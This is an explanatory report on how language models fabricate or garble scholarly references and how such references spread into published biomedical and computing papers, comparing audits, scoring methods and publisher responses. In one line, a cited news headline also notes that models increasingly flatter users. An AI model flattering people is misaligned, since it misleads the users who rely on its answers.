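Later studies found a much lower share of invented sources, but nearly the same share of real works with wrong details. The fall in fabrication is probably genuine, because Bernstein and colleagues counted any work missing from PubMed as fabricated, even if it existed elsewhere, which should have raised the 2026 figure. A multidisciplinary study by Walters and Wilder, which gave two models the same topics, also found a fall, from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4.

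It is unclear how much of the fall is due to better models. ChatGPT-5 could search the web automatically, and the researchers did not record when it did. The questions also came from published guidelines, whose evidence is easier to find than papers on topics such as healthcare disparities in dermatology. Bernstein and colleagues mention an earlier test on the hip fracture guideline in which ChatGPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, fabricated 7.9% of its references, almost the same share as ChatGPT-5. They warn against concluding from this that the newer model is better or worse.

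The accuracy figures are even harder to compare because each study checked different fields. Bernstein and colleagues marked a title wrong for any difference from PubMed, so a title cut short at the colon counted as an error. This may explain why they found more errors in titles than in author lists (16.23% wrong), while Chen and colleagues found the reverse for open models.

ChatGPT-5 sometimes made a more serious title error by joining parts of two similar titles. It also did worse on studies that shared authors, journals or years with others, much as GPT-4.1 did with the papers on generative adversarial networks. At least 645 references had wrong titles but were not among the 195 counted as fabricated. Some of these may be blends that match no single work, and a stricter grader might have called them fabricated.

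Errors also clustered within answers. Of the 350 answers, 28 (8%) had no faulty references. An average answer had about eight references, and if each had an independent 49% chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of answers of that length would be entirely correct. The clustering may have occurred because ChatGPT searched the web for some questions and relied on memory for others. Some questions may also concern better-known studies.

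In November 2026, Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* described a Stanford University study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references, so the 7% figure may already be out of date. A fall in invented references does not show that the persistent errors in real ones have also become less common.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

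How often a model fabricates references can depend as much on the topic as on the model. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three psychiatric conditions, one a general overview and the other on digital treatments such as apps and online therapy.

| Condition | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both | Real references fully correct |
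|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% | 29% |

Depression is the best known of the three and has the largest literature. Linardon and colleagues note that there have been more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. The results fit Smith and colleagues' formula, in which a model's references improve as the number of works on a topic grows.

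The effect of a narrower question is less clear. The share of fabricated references rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o wrote only one review for each prompt, so a single unusual answer could account for either change. The significance tests also assume that references are independent, although errors in the same answer may be related.

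An earlier test of Google's Bard, which Linardon and colleagues summarise, suggests that the wording of a request can also affect the kind of error. Bard gave ten references when asked about hallucinations in schizophrenia, a broad topic, and none were accurate. When asked about using language-processing software to assess suicidal behaviour, it gave five real titles, all with the wrong authors.

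The 2023 studies also found large differences between topics. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 66% of the references on healthcare disparities were fabricated, compared with 36% on prevention and 34% on recent advances. The rate ranged from one in ten references in immunology to nine in twelve in pulmonology, but these samples are too small to rank the fields. In the kidney study, 62% of the references on general nephrology were fully correct, but none of those on peritoneal dialysis were.

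### From chatbot answers to published papers

Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, headlined its weekly digest of 28 November "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" (*Weekend reads*, 2026). Even if that proves true of new models, papers written with older ones are still in the literature.

A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in Britain could not find two references from one of these papers, an article on mental health after bowel diversion surgery, and asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help. Waite checked the journal issues where the two articles should have been and found different ones. She then searched for the remaining references. Retraction Watch reported that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist.

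The article had appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal. Its author said that AI tools had added false references during redrafting and that some had stayed in so she could check them later. She said she had then submitted the wrong draft. She sent Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 sources, but the site could verify only four. The 25 sources in a third list appeared to be real. She said the article's claims would not change.

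Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew the chatbot might invent some. A journal editor still found an invented one. Topaz then decided to measure how many such references are published.

### The Lancet audit

Topaz and four colleagues published the result in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They started with 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and contained about 126 million references.

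CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that checked the 97.1 million references whose DOI or PubMed ID it could look up. The program retrieved the record at each identifier and measured how closely the record's text matched the reference. A large mismatch could mean an invented source, but it could also mean a mistyped identifier or an abbreviated title, so the program passed the mismatches through several filters, one of which used a language model.

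It then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error if the title appeared in any of them and otherwise classed the reference as fabricated.

Fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers. There were 4,046 in total, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate.

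The more widely quoted twelvefold rise is measured in references rather than papers. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the rate stayed at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and began to climb steeply in mid-2024. It reached 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabricated references matched the paper's narrow subject, were dated 2023 or 2024, and named real urologists as authors.

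Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). These figures fit the audit's totals only if they count affected papers, since the audit found 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 overall. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz told Lin, so they have more chances to include a false one. The figures therefore do not show that an individual reference in a review is more likely to be fabricated. The medical risk is still higher, because people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

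The program's precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. If that held for the whole set, about 3,680 of the 4,046 were fabricated and about 360 were false alarms. Spread evenly over all the papers, the false alarms would add about 1.5 per 10,000 to each year's rate. That would matter for 2023, when the rate was only 4, but they could not explain the rise to 56.9.

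Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, was more cautious. She told Retraction Watch that the researchers had validated the system on 500 records but had given too few details of their methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

### What the audit could not detect

Precision does not measure how many fabricated references the program missed. Practical Neurology lists the lack of an estimate for recall, or the detection rate, among the audit's limitations. The program would have missed several kinds of fabricated reference.

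The largest gap is the 23% of references that the program did not check, about 28 million in all. If an invented source had no DOI or PubMed ID, or had a made-up DOI that led nowhere, the program had no record to compare it with. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article gave an example from outside medicine, a 2025 paper in *Applied Materials Today* with at least nine apparently invented references. All nine had dead DOIs, and one listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

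The same reader suggested that publishers' software, rather than the authors or their chatbots, adds many of the working identifiers in PubMed Central by matching each reference to the nearest record. If so, the software added some of the borrowed identifiers in the audit, and the audit would have caught an invented reference only when the software had attached another paper's identifier to it.

A reference with a real title but the wrong authors would also pass. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the program checks whether the title appears in any of the four databases, and a real title like these does. At most, the program would have recorded a reference error. The five references that Bard gave on suicidal behaviour would therefore not have increased the count.

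The program could also miss an invented title that several authors had copied, because such a title can have its own entry in Google Scholar. The program would have found that entry and treated the work as real, so the most copied inventions may be the least likely to appear in the total.

For these reasons, 4,046 is probably well below the true number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the *Lancet* audit with one by Zhao and colleagues, which searched for titles whether or not a reference had an identifier. Zhao and colleagues put the 2025 rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% of references, about 20 times the rate the *Lancet* audit found for the end of that year. Title searches can overcount, however, because they can mistake a real but unlisted work for an invented one.

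### Language models or paper mills

Topaz and colleagues showed that fabricated references had increased, but they could not tell who or what had produced each one. Their main evidence that language models were responsible is the timing of the increase. The models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But a paper submitted soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have appeared by mid-2023, a year before the steep rise began. The timing fits only if heavy use of AI in manuscripts started around the end of 2023.

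Paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts to researchers who need publications, could also have caused part of the increase. If more of their papers appeared in open-access journals in 2024 and 2025, the rate would have risen even if other authors had changed nothing. A change in which journals PubMed Central includes could also have raised the rate.

The data contain some evidence of paper mill activity. The same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers had a total of 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the affected papers were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where others have also found paper mills. One publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals.

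However, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by authors who did not check a chatbot's output. Both explanations can be true, because a paper mill can use a language model to write its papers. Comparing the same journals before and after mid-2024 would show how much of the rise came from a change in the mix of journals, but it would not distinguish paper mills that used chatbots from ordinary authors who did.

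### How publishers have responded

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, and about 45 had been corrected or retracted. Many of the papers were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem.

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns submissions with doubtful references to their authors. It usually rejects a submission if those references make up more than a small share of the list or undermine the manuscript. PLOS said it was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and is for the author's institution to judge. Five other publishers did not reply before the audit came out. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, had earlier responded to questions about the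 bowel surgery article by saying that references often lack DOIs and that simple checking tools can wrongly flag genuine ones.

Editors and researchers disagree about how to handle a paper that contains a false reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of *JAMA* journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract such papers. They reason that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions would make others check their references. Topaz and David Resnik would retract only when the false references support the paper's conclusions. Topaz prefers a correction for one or two incidental false references. That seems proportionate for an honest mistake, but it requires an editor to work out what each reference was supporting. The audit did not attempt this, which is why Mohammad Hosseini called it "simplistic".

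Journals can also leave known fabricated references uncorrected. In November 2025, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, another Springer Nature title, published an article that criticised PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. One of the article's references credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article that does not exist. PubPeer users soon listed five references that appeared to be invented. According to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026), the journal had not updated the article by 4 November 2026.

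## Fabricated references across the research literature

Outside medicine, researchers have measured fabrication both by asking models for references and by searching published papers for references that match no real publication. Asking models gives much higher rates, because most references in published papers never came from a model and because authors, editors and reviewers remove some of the false ones.

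### Models asked for references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers like those first-year American college students write, on topics from Stonehenge to Brexit. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources per paper. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414.

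The improvement was largest for journal articles, where the share of invented citations fell from 73% to 18%. For book chapters the share stayed at 70%, although the two models together cited only 33 chapters. Almost all the citations to invented articles named a real journal. One paper written by GPT-3.5 included a warning that its references were samples and did not represent actual sources.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 later models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, by asking each for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. About half of the 331,809 usable references had a title that matched no existing work. The rate was 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1, 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5 and 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

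The share of invalid references rose with the date on the reference, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. An invented work has no true date, so the rise partly reflects which years models put on invented references, and it does not mean that a model would get 99% of real 2025 papers wrong. But a recent date on a reference written from memory is a good reason to look it up.

Naser's audit covered 69,557 references from ten models across four subjects. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%), while GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%). But GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as most of the other models did for the same prompts, so some of its advantage may come from stopping before it reached papers it could reproduce less reliably.

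Naser also put the same topics to the models without asking for sources. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference.

### Why the rates differ so much

Fabrication rates vary widely by subject, even within one model. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in the catch-all category "other computer science". In Naser's audit, the average rate was 26.6% for language processing and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, which has fewer freely available papers.

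The prompt also affects which references a model fabricates. Xu and colleagues found that every reference Grok 4 Fast gave on artificial intelligence was invalid, and that it had assembled most of them from the example papers in their prompt. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of four Llama models in which references changed between turns of a conversation. Fabrication rates ranged from 29% to 86%, although the topic stayed the same.

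Scoring can change a rate as much as the choice of model does. Naser gave each reference a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall fabrication rate from about 42% to 17%, and the range across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and that model judged 71 to be real. The lower cut-off therefore gives a better estimate of how many cited works don't exist.

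Neither cut-off reliably catches references with the wrong authors. A reference with a perfect title, the right year and no correct authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, so it counts as real. If the year is also wrong, it scores 60 and counts as fabricated. Walters and Wilder required both the title and the authors to match or nearly match, so they would have counted both references as fabricated.

Two models appear in both of the larger tests:

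| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek's rate is less than a third of Llama's in the first column, but slightly higher than Llama's in the last. If both studies tested the same versions of these models, differences in subjects, prompts and scoring must explain the reversal. A model's fabrication rate is therefore not fixed, and a ranking from one study may not hold in another. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also reports that studies check from three citation fields to more than seven.

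Few of these tests cover models released in 2026. Naser's audit includes one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with a rate of 47.2% at the stricter cut-off and 23.8% at the looser one, the highest of the ten models. In the GPT-5.5 test described earlier, 15% to 22% of references had no match, depending on reasoning effort. Neither test covers the leading models of late 2026.

Both of those tests relied on the models' memory. Xu and colleagues also tried turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning, and found no consistent benefit. But they accessed the models through an intermediary and acknowledge that its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* tested commercial models that had real search results, and those models still invented 3% to 13% of the links they gave.

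### An estimate from 111 million references

The rate at which models fabricate references when prompted can't show how many fabricated references reach the literature. To estimate that number, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

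The researchers searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed websites and other non-academic sources from the remainder and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After a second search, 1.54% of references still had no match. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar.

Some references remained unmatched in every year, including those before ChatGPT. They cite obscure reports, or contain errors that defeat the search. Zhao and colleagues treated the rate before 2023 as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. In simplified form:

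estimated fabricated references = N × (u − b)

Here N is the number of references in a period, u is the share without a match and b is the baseline share. The actual calculation uses a regression, but the principle is the same.

| Archive | References examined | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
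| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives received 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, but the researchers examined only a tenth of its recent papers, so most of the estimate is scaled up from a sample. That sample contained 19 million references, so scaling it up is less of a concern than the choice of baseline.

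The method can estimate the total number of fabricated references, but it can't show which ones they are. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 references had no match in 2021 and that 1,400 have none now. The estimate would be the excess, 400. An unmatched reference picked at random would then have a 29% chance of being fabricated, so an editor who treated every unmatched reference as fabricated would be wrong in most cases.

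The total depends on ordinary failures staying at their old rate. If authors began citing more recent reports that the databases had not yet indexed, the excess would include genuine works. But the rate was stable until late 2022, and the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and fabricated references was 0.44. These patterns are good evidence that language models caused much of the rise, though the correlation leaves a lot of variation unexplained.

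Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method counts only titles that don't exist, and it treats a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, even when nobody can find the work.

Naddaf and Quill separately estimate the number of affected publications. The *Nature* team's 65 confirmed cases came from a random sample of about 4,000 publications from 2025. If the same rate held for all 7 million or so publications that year, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Accounting for sampling error alone, the range is about 85,000 to 140,000. The true rate in the sample could also be higher, because the team checked only 100 of the publications by hand.

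The two estimates can't be compared directly, since one counts references in four archives and the other counts publications everywhere. But both imply that the problem is widespread and that a typical paper has no fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues also found that most of the growth came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points. The share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points on arXiv and 2.0 points on SSRN. The general pattern is what one would expect if authors add a few chatbot suggestions to a list they otherwise compiled themselves.

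### Who gets credit for works that don't exist

Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers references whose titles don't exist. The names listed on these references help to show whether the whole source was invented or real authors were credited with a non-existent work. On arXiv, names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than names in comparable genuine references to match a published researcher's profile.

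This difference is relative, and many of the names in fabricated references still matched. If 80 of every 100 names in genuine references had a profile, about 62 of every 100 in fabricated ones would too. The researchers accepted a match only when the citing paper was close in subject to the person's own work, which reduces the chance that an invented "J. Smith" matched a real one. Both kinds of fabrication therefore seem to be common, although the result doesn't give the share of each. A single reference can also list a real researcher next to an invented one.

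The real people credited in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people named in genuine references from the same month and field. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' account of how familiar names prompt a model to answer. It also fits a simpler explanation, that well-known names appear more often in training data, so a model is more likely to generate them. The published papers don't contain enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

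The combinations of authors were less realistic than the individual names. In many fields, the last author is a senior researcher who has published more than the first. Zhao and colleagues found that this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in fabricated references, which also listed fewer authors.

Fabricated references also favoured authors with male names, by 6.4 percentage points, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive. Genuine references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors too. If a chatbot suggested some of those genuine references, it may have shifted credit towards well-known researchers even when every work it cited was real.

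Researchers who cite non-existent works tend to be less established. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. Papers by single authors and small teams also had higher rates of non-existent references. Inexperienced researchers may be less able to recognise a false title, and a small team has fewer people to notice one.

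### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions before they appear on the site. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 of these and estimated that 2.2% of the references in the rejected manuscripts were fabricated by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany false references.

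Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. The site accepts far more papers than it rejects, so even a low rate of fabricated references among accepted papers accounts for most of the total.

Peer review removes few of the fabricated references in preprints. Researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. The comparison included only preprints that journals later published, so the figure doesn't count fabricated references in manuscripts that journals rejected.

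That may explain why Grounded AI, which sells a citation checker, has a different impression. The company's Joe Shockman told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications. The company has an interest in showing that screening works, but journals could well reject many of the worst manuscripts and still leave the reference lists of accepted papers almost unchanged. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, said she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references.

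A journal's reputation offers limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by citation impact and higher in the bottom tenth. In the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Counts at computer science conferences

In smaller audits, people can check each suspicious reference by hand. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half were real academic works, and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources.

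This left 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. Of these references, 136 gave wrong details for real works and 603 were untraceable.

The share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some invalid references predate chatbots. For example, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. If the 2020–2024 average reflects ordinary mistakes, the roughly 235 papers affected in 2025 include about 105 more than such mistakes would explain.

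In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) studied 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. They also began with a title search, then checked by hand the references that failed it. Papers with a fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The 2025 rate was 3.70% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences to meet that year.

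These figures are a minimum, since Sakai and colleagues concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. They also stopped checking a paper once they had found one fabrication, so they counted affected papers rather than fabricated references. The manual check was essential, because only 5% of the 2,256 papers with a single flagged reference contained a fabrication.

Audits that also count wrong author lists can give higher rates. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted non-existent works and substantial mismatches in the author list, but not wrong years, wrong venues or small variations in names. It found at least two likely fabrications in about one in 20 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Some award-winning papers had likely fabrications.

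One in 20 is a much higher rate than Xu and colleagues found. It would be about 22 of the 438 USENIX Security papers they collected for 2025. They found only 11 affected papers from that conference in all six years, even though they counted papers with a single invalid reference.

Part of the gap must come from real works with wrong authors, which Xu and colleagues didn't look for. The two studies also checked references differently. Russinovich and colleagues used a program that searched the web for unresolved references, and they call the results "likely" fabrications. A wrong author list can also come from a person pasting it into a reference file by mistake. Subtracting one total from the other therefore doesn't show how many real works have invented authors.

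| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Titles that fail a search and a manual check | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | Titles that fail a search, followed by a manual check of all details | 2.59% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists | About 5%, with two or more |

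Automated checks can also greatly overstate the problem. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The corrected rate is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012.

The first program had read the references from PDF files. When the space between a DOI and the web address after it was lost, the program read the two as one identifier and flagged the reference as fabricated because the identifier didn't work. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and read nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 references it flagged was fabricated, and nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers it had failed to read.

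The mistake affects the other audits to different degrees. Xu and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues also started from PDFs, but people checked the references their programs flagged. Zhao and colleagues read many of arXiv's references from source files and subtracted a baseline, which removes extraction errors that stay constant over time. An audit without either safeguard deserves much less trust.

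The published margin of error for İlter's corrected rate, 0.08% to 0.25%, was calculated as if each reference were independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. A different sample of 50 surveys could easily have given a rate outside that range.

### Real titles with the wrong authors

*Testing Our Foundations*, the computing education study mentioned at the start, gives the clearest count of real works credited to the wrong people. The researchers took 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 and linked 39,620 of them to records in the digital library of the ACM, a large computing society. They compared the author list in each linked reference with the one in its record.

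After the researchers removed false matches, 828 references remained for detailed checking. In 229 of these, the printed paper was correct and the library's data was wrong. Another 225 had errors in the author field, most often a missing name. They searched again for these 225 and 239 others whose titles had no match, and concluded that 30 were fabricated. All 30 appeared in papers from 2025 or 2026.

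Thirteen of the 30 references matched no publication. The other 17 had a real title but at least one false author. Seven of those included someone who did write the paper, while in the other ten every listed author was wrong. One of the ten credits "K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA" to Amber Arnold, Tracy Camp, Wendy DuBow and Ivory Johnson. The title and conference are correct, but none of the four wrote the paper, and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page given.

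A title search would find that paper and accept the reference, so title-only audits miss this kind of fabrication, as the *Lancet* audit did. Sakai and colleagues compared authors during their manual check, but only for references whose titles had already failed the search. Zhao and colleagues' baseline doesn't correct for these omissions, because a reference with a real title is never in the unmatched group. In the computing education sample, a title-only audit would have found at most 13 of the 30 fabrications.

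Comparing authors closes part of this gap, but only if a search for the title finds the right record. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combine parts of real works with false details. One cites "Self-Refine", a well-known AI paper, with its correct arXiv number, an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work, and the program classified the other two as harmless title variations.

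It is hard to estimate how many real titles with wrong authors the larger audits have missed. Such references make up 17 of the 30 fabrications in the computing education study, but only about a dozen of the 100 NeurIPS references that Ansari coded. GPTZero selected those 100, while the computing education researchers compared authors systematically, which may explain some of the difference. But seven of their 30 fabrications came from one paper, and they compared authors only for works in the ACM's library. Applying their proportion to Zhao and colleagues' total of 146,932 would more than double it, based on only 14 papers in one field.

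## How fabricated references are copied from paper to paper

Some false references appear in many papers because one author prints them and others copy them without looking for the source, as authors did long before chatbots. A chatbot can also repeat a false reference to someone else. Google Scholar then creates an entry for the title from the reference lists that contain it, and a later author who finds the entry may assume that the work exists.

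### Repeated misprints

If the same wrong page number appears in several papers' citations of a work, it was probably copied, because people rarely make the same typing error independently. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors had read the papers they cited.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's *An introduction to the theory of citing* gives the example of a renowned paper with 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct. So 45 authors introduced an error and 151 repeated one, an average of about 3.4 repeats per misprint (151 / 45).

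The method assumes that authors copy correct references as readily as misprinted ones. Each reference that an author took from the original paper would then have led to an average of n = 3.4 copies, so the share taken from the original is:

R = 1 / (1 + n) = 45 / 196 = 0.23

Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original. Their data don't establish this, since someone can copy a reference from another paper and still read the work. After a public debate about this, they presented the estimate in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* as the share of citations that authors had copied. The method also works only for very famous papers, because misprints in citations of other papers are too rare. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they studied twelve such famous papers and found that most misprints repeated earlier ones. Authors who cite obscure papers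 may behave differently.

Authors have also repeatedly cited a work that never existed. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that nearly 400 journal articles and conference papers cited "The art of writing a scientific article", which Elsevier had invented to show authors how to format a reference. Two years later the count was above 500, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019), which attributes the citations to careless writing, poor quality control and possibly a software fault. Elsevier had published the citing papers, so their authors may have copied the reference from its instructions or templates rather than from one another.

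### One wrong title in 16 papers

A shared source may also explain the error that the conference audit by Xu and colleagues found most often. Sixteen papers at AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS cited "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of that title. The real paper, which Dan Hendrycks and others presented at ICLR in 2020, is called "AugMix: A simple data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty". The reference has the right lead author, conference and year, so this is a metadata error.

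Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's papers and reviews, returned the wrong title. Authors who used the button would have got the error directly from the site. In their survey, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly used Google Scholar's cite button, 17.9% exported references from publishers, and only 4.8% copied entries from other papers. One bad record in a popular tool can therefore reach many authors who never see each other's reference lists.

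The researchers traced one clear chain of copying, in which a paper at a leading conference gave wrong details for a work and later papers repeated them. But repetition was uncommon in their sample. The ten most repeated errors account for 48 of the 739 invalid references, or about 6%. The most common error after the AugMix one appeared in only seven papers. The audit covered only eight conferences, so it could not show how many of the other errors had come from papers published elsewhere.

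Another reference has a Google Scholar record, but no one can find the paper. A 2024 USENIX Security paper cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", in volume 54 of *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*, dated 2018. The journal's archive contains no such article, and the volume and page numbers don't fit that year.

The record exists because other papers cite the title. Xu and colleagues noticed that these citations came from a consistent group of researchers, and they suspect that the source is an internal or restricted document. If so, the work exists but the journal details are wrong. Readers can't tell from the record whether the work exists, because Google Scholar can create the same kind of entry for an unavailable report and for an invented one.

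Information Matters points out that many researchers assume a paper must exist if it appears in Google Scholar. But Google Scholar also lists some nonexistent papers that other papers have cited. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references to nonexistent papers already listed this way has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied.

### "Education governance and datafication"

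The best-documented recent example is a nonexistent paper attributed to Ben Williamson, an education researcher. In December 2025 he found it in the reference list of a manuscript submitted to the journal he edits. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reproduces part of his blog post about the discovery. A quick search turned up a second version of the citation with a different journal and an extra author.

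| Field | Version in the manuscript | Version found online | What is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | B. Williamson | B. Williamson and N. Piattoeva | The two have written together |
| Title | Education governance and datafication | The same | All three are subjects that Williamson studies |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* | Williamson has published in the first; the pair have not published in the second |
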